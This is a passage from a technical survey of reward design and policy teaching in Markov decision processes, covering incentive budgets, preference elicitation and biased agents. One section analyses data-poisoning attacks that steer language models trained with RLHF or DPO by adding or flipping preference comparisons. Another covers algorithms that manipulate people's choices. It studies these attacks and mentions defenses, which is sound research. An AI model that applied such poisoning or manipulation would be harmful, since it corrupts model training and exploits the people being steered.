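A designer who pays for good behaviour needs to know how much money the agent will collect, which the norm of the reward change does not measure. In the two-state example with a margin of 1, three changes that make the agent move in both states lead to very different payments, discounted at 0.9 per step:

| Change | Euclidean norm | Discounted payments | Agent's total discounted reward |
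|---|---|---|---|
| Raise both rewards for moving by 2 | 2.83 | 20 | 20 |
| Raise moving by 1 and lower staying by 1 in both states | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Lower both rewards for staying by 2 | 2.83 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that earns a bonus of 2 for every move collects $2/(1-0.9)=20$. Penalties for staying cost the designer nothing, because an agent that always moves never incurs them. A designer who minimized payments would therefore use only penalties, and the agent would receive nothing, compared with 10 under the original rewards.

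If incentives could be negative, the designer could make a profit. Subtracting 100 from every reward does not change which policy is best, but it takes a discounted total of 1,000 from the agent. Zhang and Parkes rule this out by requiring every incentive to be zero or positive. Without that rule, their linear program for the least expected payment would have no minimum, since the designer could always charge the agent more.

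If the designer can only add bonuses, the lowest payment that works is 20. Moving from A beats staying once by the margin only if $(1-\gamma)V(A)\ge 1+\varepsilon$, so $V(A)$ must be at least $10(1+\varepsilon)$. All of that value has to come from bonuses, because moving originally earns nothing. Half of the payment is due to the margin of 1. With a margin of 0.01, the designer would pay 10.1.

### Getting the most from a limited budget

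In their gold-star paper, Zhang and Parkes do not fix a target policy. The designer has its own reward for each state the agent visits, and looks for the incentives that maximize the expected discounted sum of these rewards, subject to a limit on the expected discounted payments. For example, a teacher may approve of several study methods without knowing which is the best one she has enough gold stars to encourage.

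This choice among policies makes the problem NP-hard. The proof uses the knapsack problem, in which someone packs the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit. In Zhang and Parkes's construction, the agent comes to the items one at a time and takes or leaves each one. Taking an item lowers the agent's reward by the item's weight and gives the designer the item's value, both scaled to cancel out discounting. Without incentives, the agent takes nothing, so the designer has to pay it an item's weight to make it take that item. Finding the best way to spend the budget therefore solves the knapsack problem.

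Suppose the designer has a budget of 4 and there are three items the agent could take. Taking the first costs the agent 3 and earns the designer 5. Taking either of the others costs the agent 2 and earns the designer 3. The first item gives the most value per unit of payment, but paying for it leaves only 1, which is too little for either of the others. The designer does better to pay for the other two, which earns 6 instead of 5. With many items, there are too many combinations to check one by one.

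The problem remains NP-hard if the designer subtracts the payments from its own reward. Zhang and Parkes left open whether it is still hard if the designer also has no spending limit.

To find exact solutions, they write the problem as a mixed integer program, which is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. The variable $X_{sa}$ is 1 if the induced policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, and 0 otherwise. The designer's value in a state, $V_G(s)$, has to equal the Q-value $Q_G(s,a)$ of the action that the agent takes there. Multiplying $Q_G(s,a)$ by $X_{sa}$ would express this, but a linear program cannot multiply two unknowns. Zhang and Parkes use a pair of inequalities instead:

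$$-M(1-X_{sa}) \ \le\ V_G(s)-Q_G(s,a)\ \le\ M(1-X_{sa}).$$

If $X_{sa}=1$, the outer terms are zero, so the value equals the Q-value. If $X_{sa}=0$, $M$ is large enough that the inequalities hold anyway. Similar inequalities define the expected payments and ensure that the agent's chosen action has the agent's highest Q-value. This technique is usually called the big-M method. It works best when $M$ is as small as the problem allows, because solvers begin by letting $X_{sa}$ be fractional, and with a very large $M$ the inequalities then constrain almost nothing.

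Zhang and Parkes tested the program on a simulated child who walks home from school and likes to stop at the park. The parents want the child to come home, preferably without the stop, and can offer limited incentives. A problem with 20 states and five actions has about $10^{14}$ policies. The solver took about 20 seconds on problems with 16 states and four to seven minutes on those with 20, and the time appeared to grow exponentially.

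### Environments that allow good approximations

Some reward design problems, like knapsack problems, are hard to solve exactly but easy to approximate. *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs*, by Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues, gives efficient approximation methods for two kinds of environment, both with a fixed number of steps.

Their budget limits the sum of all the bonuses offered, which can be more or less than the agent collects. In the two-state example, bonuses of 2 for each kind of move add up to 4, but the agent collects them repeatedly, so it can receive more than 4. If the agent instead ends up at random in just one of ten states, each with a bonus of 1, the designer offers 10 but pays only 1.

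The first kind of environment is a tree, where each state can be reached directly from only one other state, though chance may decide where an action leads. The problem is NP-hard even in a tree with two steps. Chance sends the agent to one of many states, and in each state the designer can pay for an action that the agent dislikes. Deciding which of these actions to pay for is again a knapsack problem. Without chance, the problem is easy, because each policy leads to a single end state and the designer can check every end state.

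The algorithm for trees raises the reward for each desired action by the amount its original Q-value falls short of the best action's. Banihashem and colleagues use the same change to prove their upper bounds. These are the cheapest bonuses that get the agent to follow the desired policy, and they leave it exactly as well off as it was without them, so the bonus needed in one state does not depend on the bonuses later in the tree. Each bonus only makes the desired action tie with the best alternative, but Ben-Porat and colleagues show that a tiny additional bonus can break the tie.

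The algorithm works backward from the ends of the tree. For each state and each budget, it calculates the best result the designer can achieve from that state on, trying every way of dividing the budget among the next states. It considers only budgets that are multiples of a small unit, to keep the number of possibilities manageable. The designer does at least as well as the best solution for a budget of $B$, but may have to spend up to $B(1+\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ can be as small as desired. The bound on the running time grows with the fourth power of the number of states, and halving $\alpha$ makes the bound eight times as large.

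The second kind of environment has no chance events, but several paths may lead to the same state. The algorithm for trees does not work here, because it could assign a state a different budget for each path that leads there. Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that the designer can induce a path if and only if the agent's original reward on it is at most the budget $B$ below the agent's best. In one of their examples, the agent's favourite path gives the agent 8 and the designer 2. A second path gives the agent 7 and the designer 3.5, and the designer's favourite gives the agent 6 and the designer 5. A budget of 1 is enough to induce the second path, and 2 is enough for the third.

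Finding the best affordable path is still NP-hard, because it is equivalent to finding the shortest route through a network subject to a weight limit. The algorithm rounds all rewards to multiples of $\varepsilon$, which here is a rounding unit, not a margin. For each state, it keeps only the pairs of agent and designer rewards that no other pair improves on. For a task with $H$ steps, its result is within $H\varepsilon$ of the best possible for budget $B$, and it needs a budget of at most $B+H\varepsilon$.

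A designer who cannot exceed the budget can run either algorithm with a smaller budget, but the guarantee is then relative only to the best result achievable with that smaller budget. Neither guarantee covers environments that have both chance events and several routes to the same state, as most realistic environments do.

### Paying for results

In contract theory, the principal usually cannot see what the agent does and has to base the payment on the outcome. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) explains that linear programming can find the optimal contract in the classic model, but that this contract may be hard to understand and may work badly if the model is slightly wrong. It therefore also discusses linear contracts, which pay the agent a fixed share of what the principal earns.

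*Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends this model to MDPs. In each state, the principal offers a payment for each possible outcome, and the outcome also determines the next state. If every action has its own outcome, the principal can tell what the agent did, and the model is similar to that of Ben-Porat and colleagues. *Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat* (2024) also studies hidden actions in tasks with a fixed number of steps, and lets the principal choose contracts at random.

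Without an overall budget, the principal can compute contracts one step at a time. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues, 2026) starts at the last step and works backwards. For each state and action, a linear program finds the lowest expected payment that makes the agent choose that action. The principal then picks the action worth the most after subtracting the payment. There is no knapsack problem, because paying for one action does not reduce the money available for another.

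A budget makes the problem hard again, and *Sequential Contract Design for Budgeted Crowdsourcing* (2026) proves that finding the best adaptive policy is then NP-hard even for two agents with two actions each. Even without a budget, contracts can be hard to compute if an agent chooses a combination of actions. *Combinatorial Contract Design* (2025) reports a 2024 proof by Ezra and colleagues that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can guarantee any fixed fraction of the optimum when actions have diminishing returns.

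Yılmaz and colleagues also consider an agent with false beliefs about the environment, which can make promises cheaper to keep. Suppose that effort costs the agent 1. Effort leads to a good result half of the time and to a spectacular one 5% of the time, while idleness leads to neither. If the agent knows this, the principal can promise 2 for a good result and pay 1 on average. If the agent believes that effort has a 20% chance of a spectacular result, the principal can instead promise 5 for that result and pay only 0.25 on average. The agent expects to break even but loses 0.75 on average. Added rewards can therefore leave an agent worse off if it misunderstands its environment.

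Yılmaz and colleagues found the same pattern in 20 randomly generated trials with five states, three actions and three steps. When the agent's beliefs differed from the truth, the principal promised more in total but paid less, and ended up better off.

The principal may not know what the agent believes. Yılmaz and colleagues give the principal a list of candidate beliefs and a probability for each. In each round, the principal picks a belief at random according to these probabilities, offers the contract that would be best if the agent held that belief, and updates the probabilities after seeing what the agent does.

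### Learning preferences by making offers

Zhang and Parkes had already used offers to learn an agent's preferences in 2008. Watching the agent is not enough, because its behaviour does not show how strong those preferences are. If an agent in the two-state example always stays, staying might be worth 1 more to it than moving, or 100 more. Inverse reinforcement learning alone cannot tell these cases apart, because multiplying all the agent's rewards by the same positive number leaves its best policy unchanged.

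The designer could ask the agent about its preferences, but Zhang and Parkes expect that agents would struggle to assign a number to each state or to compare policies they have never considered. They also object that questioning is intrusive and that a designer who cannot impose actions on an agent probably cannot make it answer questions either.

Their alternative, active indirect elicitation, works as follows when there is a fixed target policy:

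1. Guess the agent's rewards. The guess must be consistent with everything the agent has done so far, and there must be affordable incentives that would induce the target policy by the required margin if the guess were right.
2. Offer those incentives and observe the agent's new policy.
3. If the agent adopts the target policy, stop.
4. Otherwise, the guess was wrong. The new policy must be optimal for the agent's true rewards plus the incentives, which gives a new set of linear inequalities that the true rewards must satisfy. Add these and return to step 1.
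5. If no possible guess remains, conclude that no affordable incentives can induce the target policy by the margin.

For example, suppose that staying is worth the same unknown amount $r$ in both states, moving is worth nothing, and the designer can pay up to 8 per move. With a margin of 1, the designer only needs to consider values of $r$ up to 7. The first guess is 3.5, halfway between 0 and 7, so the designer offers 4.5 per move. If $r$ is 6, the agent keeps staying, and the designer learns that $r$ is at least 4.5. The next guess is 5.75, so the designer offers 6.75, and the agent moves.

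This method finds incentives that work, but not necessarily the cheapest ones. If $r$ were 1, the first offer of 4.5 would succeed, and the designer would never learn that 2 was enough. To keep the problem simple, Zhang and Parkes drop the requirement to minimize payments here. The designer could try lower offers afterwards, but the agent might abandon the target policy for a time.

If the designer has not fixed a target policy, they can't stop as soon as an offer works, because another affordable policy might be better. In Zhang and Parkes's method, the designer therefore keeps the best incentives found so far and considers only guesses under which the result would improve by at least some small amount $\kappa$. When no such guess remains, the result is within $\kappa$ of the best the designer could achieve with affordable incentives and the required margin.

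### How many offers are necessary?

The margin guarantees that the search will end. If the agent's true rewards were very close to the guess, the incentives would have worked, so a failed offer rules out a small box of reward functions around the guess. Each box has sides of about $\delta=\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/(2\gamma)$, and if no reward is larger than $R_{\max}$, about $(R_{\max}/\delta)^{|S|}$ boxes fit into the space of possible rewards. With 20 states, a margin of 0.01, a discount factor of 0.7 and rewards of at most 4, that is more than $10^{65}$ boxes.

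The designer can do much better by guessing the centroid, or centre of mass, of the remaining possibilities. With a fixed target policy, these form a convex region. Branko Grünbaum proved in 1960 that any flat cut through the centroid of a convex region leaves at least $1/e$ of its volume, or about 37%, on each side. A failed offer rules out the centroid and everything on one side of such a cut, so it removes at least 37% of the remaining possibilities. Zhang and Parkes use this to show that the number of offers is at most

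$$|S|\,\log_b\frac{R_{\max}}{\delta},\qquad b=\frac{1}{1-1/e}\approx1.58.$$

With the numbers above, this is about 330 offers instead of $10^{65}$. The bound is logarithmic in the number of boxes. Computing the centroid exactly is very hard, but the average of a random sample of points is close enough to give a logarithmic bound with probability as near to 1 as desired. *Policy Teaching Through Reward Function Learning* also extends the approach to cases where the designer sees or cares about only part of the agent's policy.

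The argument can fail if the target policy isn't fixed in advance. The remaining possibilities are all the rewards for which at least one better policy is affordable. These rewards form one region for each policy, and the centroid of the regions' union may lie outside all of them. For this case, the 2008 paper proves only that the search ends after finitely many offers, with a bound based on the number of boxes.

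Zhang and colleagues later gave conditions under which a logarithmic bound still holds in their general framework for environment design. The possibilities must form a convex region in every round, the designer must be able to find a flat cut that separates a failed guess from what remains, and the agent's choice must stay the same under small changes in its preferences. The designer then searches for the highest achievable value by repeatedly halving the range it could lie in. Zhang and colleagues show how to meet these conditions when the agent solves a linear program, such as a resource allocation problem, and the designer wants one particular decision.

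Even approximating the centroid is slow for large problems, so Zhang and Parkes recommend a faster method. The designer picks a guess far from the edges of the remaining region, together with incentives that would induce the desired policy by a wide margin. A failed offer rules out a large box around the guess. In the simulations of the child walking home, this method took fewer than seven offers on average for every problem size. The other three methods they tried also averaged fewer than 15 offers on the larger problems. In a simulated advertising network, where an advertiser wanted a publisher to arrange a website's links in a particular way, the search took about ten offers for problems with up to 100 states.

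These numbers are far below the theoretical bounds, but the simulated agents planned perfectly and had fixed preferences, and the designer could see their whole policy after each offer. With people, each offer would take much longer. Parents would have to wait for their child to settle into a new routine before drawing any conclusions.

### Holding out for a better offer

Zhang and Parkes also assume that the agent responds to each offer without considering how its response will affect later ones. An agent that understands the method could pretend to have stronger preferences than it does. In the two-state example, suppose that staying is worth only 1. The designer first offers 4.5 per move. If the agent refuses and stays, the designer offers 6.75, and after a second refusal, 7.875. A third refusal would rule out every value of $r$ that the designer can afford to match, so the designer would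 give up.

Holding out has a cost, since the agent earns 1 per step instead of 4.5 until it accepts. Let $\beta$ be how much the agent values a reward one round later, compared with the same reward now. Refusing the first offer and accepting the second is better than accepting immediately if

$$(1-\beta)\times1+\beta\times6.75>4.5,$$

which means that $\beta$ must be greater than about 0.61. Refusing the second offer as well is worthwhile if $\beta$ is greater than about 0.84.

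The designer can discourage holding out by making each round longer. If the agent's discount factor is 0.9 per step, a round of five steps reduces $\beta$ to 0.59, and the agent should accept the first offer. But if its discount factor is 0.99, holding out is worthwhile for rounds of up to 49 steps. Longer rounds also slow down the search.

Even a patient agent has a reason to accept eventually, because it loses the incentives if the designer gives up. Zhang and colleagues report that a sufficiently patient agent will end up adopting the target policy if it prefers any incentives to none and the designer cares only about whether it does. This result doesn't limit how much the designer pays. In the example, a patient agent can raise the payment from 4.5 to 7.875 per move, although 2 would have been enough.

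The threat of giving up is weaker when the target policy is open, because the designer keeps the best incentives found so far. Suppose a child refuses every offer to come straight home, but accepts one to come home after stopping at the park. The parents will conclude that no reward they can offer will get them a better result, and the child will get both the park and the reward. Zhang and Parkes acknowledge that their method for this version does not handle strategic agents.

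Recent work by Yılmaz and colleagues has the same difficulty. It assumes that the agent gives its best response to each contract, so an agent could mislead the principal by acting as if it had different beliefs. A designer who could credibly commit to a single final offer would remove the agent's reason to hold out for a better one, but would have to choose that offer without learning anything from earlier ones.

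## What if the agent does not maximize reward exactly?

Most of the results so far assume that the agent finds and follows its best policy. Real agents may follow a slightly worse policy, act partly at random, stick to old habits or give too little weight to the future. A designer can allow for small errors by widening the gap in total reward between the target policy and the alternatives. Other departures make some target policies impossible to induce, or make incentives useless unless the designer knows how the agent errs.

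### What the margin protects against

A score margin of $\varepsilon$ is enough for the agent of Banihashem and colleagues, which accepts only deterministic policies that score within $\varepsilon$ of the best. A margin in Q-values also protects against misjudged rewards. Suppose the agent's estimate of each reward is wrong by at most $\eta$. By the reasoning behind Ma and colleagues' lower bound, its Q-values are then wrong by at most $\eta/(1-\gamma)$ and the gap between two of them by at most twice that, so the target remains the agent's choice as long as

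$$\eta < \tfrac12(1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon.$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, a margin of 1 withstands errors of up to 0.05. The agent that chooses a room and stays there forever needs the full margin to withstand errors of that size, because an error about a room's reward recurs at every step. In the two-state example, most of the errors cancel out, so the same margin withstands errors of almost 0.5.

The margin gives a weaker guarantee if the agent can randomize. Suppose the target's score is $G$ above that of its closest rival, and the agent accepts any expected loss below $\varepsilon$. Before it starts, the agent can pick the rival with probability $p$ and the target otherwise. Its expected loss is then $pG$, so it may choose any $p$ below $\varepsilon/G$. If $G=\varepsilon$, the agent can't always follow the rival, but it can do so 99% of the time. Keeping $p$ below 1% requires a gap of $100\,\varepsilon$,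 and no finite gap forces $p$ to be zero.

### Agents held close to a reference policy

Some agents randomize in a predictable way because they pay a penalty for departing from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, such as their earlier habits. For a single decision, such an agent chooses the probabilities $\pi(a)$ that maximize

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a)\;-\;\beta\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}.$$

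The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies, and $\beta>0$ sets the strength of the penalty. At the maximum, the agent gains nothing by shifting a little probability from one action to another, so $r(a)-\beta\log\big(\pi(a)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\big)$ must be the same for every action. Solving for the policy, and then for the rewards that produce a target policy $\pi^{\dagger}$, gives

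$$\pi(a)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta},\qquad r(a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{\dagger}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}+c,$$

where $c$ can be any constant. If all rewards are equal at first, the agent follows the reference policy, and the formula on the right gives the change that the designer has to make. If they are unequal, the designer replaces $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in that formula with the agent's current policy.

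Suppose an agent goes left 90% of the time and right 10%, and the designer wants to reverse these percentages. The odds of going right must rise from 1:9 to 9:1, a factor of 81, so the reward for going right must exceed the reward for going left by $\beta\log 81\approx4.4\beta$. The smallest such change, measured by the Euclidean norm, raises the reward for going right by $2.2\beta$ and lowers the reward for going left by the same amount. An agent that maximized reward exactly would switch for any positive difference.

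Getting the agent to go right 99% of the time takes a difference of $6.8\beta$, and 99.9% takes $9.1\beta$. Each further tenfold cut in the probability of going left adds about $2.3\beta$. That probability never reaches zero, because $e^{r/\beta}$ is positive for every finite reward. A designer therefore cannot make this agent deterministic unless the reference policy already is, and has to decide how closely the agent should match the target. No reward can make the agent take an action that the reference policy never takes.

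The same reasoning works for many steps. If $V(s)$ is the value of a state under the target policy, with the penalties included, then

$$R(s,a)=\Big[V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,V(s')\Big]+\beta\log\frac{\pi^{\dagger}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}.$$

The designer can choose $V$ freely, as in the formula for an exact maximizer. For a maximizer, each unwanted action only has to fall short by at least $\varepsilon$, but here the target probabilities determine every shortfall exactly.

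### Changing comparisons instead of rewards

Developers use this kind of penalty when they train language models on human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model to the comparisons. They then train the language model to earn a high reward without moving far from a reference model. The reward model usually assumes that people prefer answer $a$ to answer $a'$ with probability

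$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(a'))}}.$$

Whoever supplies the comparisons can influence the language model without changing any reward directly. If "left" and "right" were two answers and $\beta$ were 1, reversing the 90/10 split would require comparisons to favour "right" 81 times out of 82, assuming the reward model fits them exactly. With $\beta=0.1$, the necessary reward difference is only 0.44, so a 61% majority is enough.

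Direct preference optimization (DPO) fits the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It replaces the reward in the preference formula with $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The unknown constant $c$ cancels because the formula depends only on differences between rewards.

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, prove bounds for both methods on how many comparisons an attacker would have to add to produce a chosen policy. Their attacker knows the existing data and the learner, and can find a pair of answers that differ in any desired way. Rewards are weighted sums of features of the answers, with weights $\omega$. Policies have a similar form, with parameters $\theta$.

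If there are no existing data, the attacker of an RLHF learner with a KL penalty needs at most about

$$\frac{\lambda\,\lVert\omega^{\dagger}\rVert^2}{0.28}$$

comparisons, where $\omega^{\dagger}$ contains the weights of a reward function that produces the target policy. The learner penalizes large weights, and $\lambda$ is the strength of that penalty, so the attacker's data have to pull the weights away from zero. Each comparison can pull only so hard, because the fitting procedure pays little attention to comparisons that the reward model already predicts well. Doubling the weights quadruples the bound. So does doubling $\beta$, since the rewards that produce a given policy are proportional to $\beta$. When there are existing data, Nika and colleagues give an upper bound that also grows in proportion to their number.

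For DPO, the distance between the parameters of the target and reference policies, $\lVert\theta^{\dagger}-\theta_{\text{ref}}\rVert$, replaces $\lVert\omega^{\dagger}\rVert$, with a small allowance for the permitted error. Without existing data, a lower bound of the same form holds, so the number of comparisons must grow with the square of the distance.

Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO becomes harder to attack, relative to RLHF, as the target policy moves away from the reference policy. Their comparison treats $\omega^{\dagger}$ as fixed, but $\omega^{\dagger}$ also depends on the distance between the two policies. If both methods use the same features, the formula for rewards implies $\omega^{\dagger}=\beta(\theta^{\dagger}-\theta_{\text{ref}})$. Without existing data, the ratio of the DPO bound to the RLHF bound then levels off at $1/\beta^2$ as the distance grows. The ratio approaches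 100 for $\beta=0.1$ and 1 for $\beta=1$. This assumes the same $\lambda$ for both methods, although $\lambda$ regularizes the reward weights in RLHF and the policy's parameters in DPO.

Existing data also weaken the lower bound for DPO, because Nika and colleagues subtract the number of existing comparisons from it. With $\lambda=1$ and a distance of 10, the bound is about 360 without existing data, so it guarantees nothing if the data set has more than about 360 comparisons. Nika and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is informative only if the target is far from the reference policy or the data set is small.

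An attacker might instead reverse existing judgements. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) analyses the smallest number of reversals needed to lead a reward model to a given target. Given a poisoned data set, its method can produce another that yields the same reward function with fewer reversals, so a known attack may contain more reversals than an attacker needs.

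*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) proves that when DPO trains policies of the form that Nika and colleagues assume, reversing one comparison shifts the gradient by an amount that doesn't depend on the current policy. The gradient is the direction in which training adjusts the policy, and the effects of several reversals on it add up. Reward models that are linear in their features have a similar property, but for most other policies the shift changes as training proceeds. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes a defense that reduces the influence of comparisons whose reversal would matter most, without trying to identify the altered ones.

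### Steering people with a fixed number of rewards

No formula predicts exactly how a person will respond to rewards. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) announced a competition to find out whether existing models are accurate enough to steer people. Participants choose 100 times between two options, and after each choice they learn whether it earned a reward, but not whether the other option would have. The designer wants them to choose a target option as often as possible but must assign exactly 25 rewards to each option, and so can control only when the rewards are available.

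The timing of rewards matters because people see only the rewards of the option they choose. If the other option's rewards are available mainly while a person is choosing the target, that person will underestimate the other option.

Dan and Loewenstein first simulated the task with a Q-learner, which estimates the value of each option from experience and tends to choose the one with the higher estimate. There are about $6\times10^{46}$ ways to fix the reward schedule in advance. A simple one puts the target's rewards at the beginning and the other option's at the end. They compared this simple schedule with one optimized for the Q-learner and one optimized for a different model of human learning. They also tested adaptive schedules, which depend on the learner's earlier choices.

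*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) describes a program, the adversary, that learned an adaptive schedule from data on people. The researchers first trained a neural network to predict the choices of 484 people who had done the task under ordinary schedules. They then trained the adversary to steer the network's choices, and tested it on 157 new participants recruited online.

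Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem won the competition with an algorithm described in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (2025). They used no mathematical model of learning, but guessed that people like regularity. Their algorithm rewards every second choice of the target, then every third, and so on, and interrupts the pattern when a participant tries the other option. Of the 3,521 people in the competition, 262 faced one of two nearly identical versions of this algorithm.

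| Schedule | Who chose | Target choices |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, target's rewards first | Simulated Q-learner | 55% |
| Fixed, optimized for the Q-learner | Simulated Q-learner | 64% |
| Fixed, optimized for another model | Simulated Q-learner | 53% |
| Adaptive, optimized for the Q-learner | Simulated Q-learner | 70% |
| Adaptive, optimized for another model | Simulated Q-learner | 52% |
| Adaptive, learned by Dezfouli and colleagues | 157 people | 70% |
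| Adaptive, by Shani-Narkiss and colleagues | 262 people | 69.8% |

Both groups of people chose the target more than twice as often as the other option, although the two options had the same number of rewards. For the winning algorithm, the average bias was 1.16 standard deviations, a large effect by the usual standards in psychology. The algorithm also produced about five percentage points more target choices than the best fixed schedule in the competition.

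In the simulations, a schedule optimized for the wrong model of the learner did worse than the simple schedule. Dezfouli and colleagues found a similar effect when they tested each of their adversaries on the other's learner. The adversary trained on human data got a Q-learner to choose the target only 55.2% of the time, and the one trained on Q-learners got the simulated person to choose it 58.1% of the time. Each adversary got more than 73% target choices from the learner it was trained for.

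The winning algorithm's success is weaker evidence that people value regularity for its own sake, because the algorithm also hid the other option's rewards. As a result, participants experienced the target as giving rewards more often, and an ordinary reward learner would also have developed some preference for it. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment cannot separate the appeal of predictable rewards from a feeling of control or a dislike of risk.

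The bias reduced the participants' rewards. With the winning algorithm, they earned about 25 rewards on average, the same as they would have earned by choosing at random. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly earned 28, compared with 24.6 for the rest. Zhang and Parkes's guarantee that incentives leave the agent no worse off doesn't apply here, because the designer adds nothing to the total and the participants don't know the schedule.

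Dezfouli and colleagues also steered people without changing any rewards. In one task, participants had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one, which appeared in 10% of 350 trials. The adversary could only choose when the rare symbols appeared, and it did not see how each participant was responding. It learned to put more of them towards the end, when people made more mistakes. The 139 participants who faced the adversary made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random, a small but statistically clear difference.

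Their third task was a ten-round investment game. In each round, the participant received 20 units and could invest some of them with the adversary. The investment tripled, and the adversary decided how much to return. The researchers trained one adversary to maximize its own earnings and another to make the two players' earnings equal, then tested them on 209 and 155 people, respectively. The selfish adversary returned a lot at first to build trust and nothing in the last round, and it earned more than the fair one. The fair adversary produced a smaller gap in earnings than the selfish one or random repayments did.

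People differ widely around these averages. George, Iyer and colleagues, in *Attractor Inversion*, modelled behaviour in the choice task and the key-pressing task with very small neural networks, which are easier to inspect. They report that a person's behaviour before any manipulation predicts their susceptibility to it, with a correlation of −0.60, and that 36% of participants resisted. They propose looking for manipulation by fitting such a network to a user's behaviour and checking whether it has drifted outside the normal range.

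### Designing for a known bias

A designer who knows how people misjudge the future can include that error in the agent's optimization problem. Yu and Ho (2022) do this in *Environment Design for Biased Decision Makers* by replacing the discount $\gamma^t$ with a more general function $d(t)$. For a short-sighted agent, $d(t)$ is zero beyond some number of steps $\tau$. For an agent with present bias, it is $1/(1+kt)$, which falls steeply at first and then levels off.

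Present bias can make people change their minds as a reward comes closer. With $k=1$ and time in days, 10 dollars today is worth 10, and 11 dollars tomorrow is worth only 5.5. But 10 dollars in 100 days is worth 0.099, and 11 dollars in 101 days is worth 0.108. So 100 days ahead, the agent plans to wait for the 11 dollars, but when the day comes it takes the 10. No single policy describes both what the agent plans and what it does, so Yu and Ho calculate the two separately.

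Yu and Ho prove that a designer who ignores such biases and treats a short-sighted agent as a perfect planner may get an arbitrarily small fraction of what they would have achieved with a correct model. The grid worlds of Ma and colleagues suggest why. Their sparsest attack on the first grid changed only one reward, at the goal. An agent that looks only a few steps ahead would not take this change into account until it was near the goal, after it had already chosen its route.

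Yu and Ho's designer has a budget and wants to maximize its own reward. One way to do this is to change the agent's rewards in advance. Finding the best change is NP-hard, as it was for Zhang and Parkes, partly because a small change in rewards can make the agent suddenly switch actions. Yu and Ho therefore approximate the agent with one that is more likely to choose actions that look better to it. This agent's behaviour changes smoothly with the rewards, so the designer can improve the rewards by following the gradient.

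The other option is a nudge, an extra payment that the designer offers at the moment of choice. Each nudge costs the difference in perceived value between the wanted action and the one the agent would otherwise choose. The designer can calculate this cost in advance because nudges do not affect what the agent expects to happen later. If the budget only has to hold on average, a linear program finds the best plan. The knapsack difficulty does not arise because a designer who can afford only half of a nudge can offer it half of the time.

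In simulations on 1,000 random grids, nudges generally achieved more for the same budget than changing rewards in advance. But the designer has to spend budget on nudges again for each new agent, whereas one change to the environment may serve many.

Yu and Ho also ran an experiment with 300 online workers, each of whom played six navigation games on a 10 × 10 grid. They showed workers only the rewards on nearby squares to make them short-sighted. One group played the original games, another played with modified rewards, and a third received nudges.

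| | Original games | Modified rewards | Nudges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain for the designer (points) | – | 142.9 | 119.2 |
| Average cost of the intervention (points) | – | 73.7 | 50.3 |
| Moves that the short-sighted model predicted | 53.8% | 54.2% | 68.7% |
| Moves that the perfect-planner model predicted | 33.2% | 36.9% | 45.9% |

The two interventions had nearly equal gains after costs, at 69.2 and 68.9 points. They worked even though the short-sighted model failed to predict almost half of the moves in the games with modified rewards. A rough model of the agent can evidently be good enough, at least when the designer has a generous budget, as in this experiment.

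The experiment was a favourable test in two other ways. The workers and the designer had the same original rewards, so the designer only had to help them find what they already wanted. The workers were also short-sighted because the game hid distant rewards from them. That is easier to model than a bias people already have, which may vary from person to person.

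## How is the problem solved when there are too many states to list?

The convex program for a single target policy has one equation for every pair of state and action, and each equation contains transition probabilities that the designer must know. A robot arm with six joint angles and six joint speeds, each rounded to one of 100 values, has $10^{24}$ states. No computer can store that many equations, and nobody has a table of the probabilities.

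The designer can still use part of the linear program if the target policy is fixed and a simulator is available. Suppose the new reward is a weighted sum of a few hundred features, such as a robot arm's speed or its distance from an object. From any given state, the designer can try each action once, follow the target policy afterwards, and record the discounted total of every feature. The Q-values are weighted sums of these totals, so the inequalities that make the target action best are still linear in the weights. But the designer can only impose these inequalities in a sample of states, and the target action may not be best in the others.

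Most research on large problems does not fix a target policy. The designer has its own objective and searches for rewards that serve it. The rewards $r_x$ depend on parameters $x$, often the weights of a neural network, and the agent's policy $\pi_\theta$ depends on parameters $\theta$. If $f$ is the designer's loss and $J$ is the agent's expected discounted reward, the problem is

$$\min_x\ f(x,\theta^*(x))\quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*(x)=\arg\max_\theta J(x,\theta).$$

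The loss can include a modification cost. The search changes $x$ in small steps that reduce $f$, which requires the hypergradient, a derivative that takes the agent's response into account:

$$\frac{df}{dx}=\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}+\frac{d\theta^*}{dx}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta}.$$

The first term is usually easy to compute, but the second is hard because it depends on how the agent's best policy changes with the rewards.

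### Differentiating through the agent's best policy

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, calculate this shift from the condition for an optimum. At the agent's best policy, the gradient $\nabla_\theta J(x,\theta^*(x))$ is zero. This is true for every $x$, so the derivative of that gradient with respect to $x$ is also zero:

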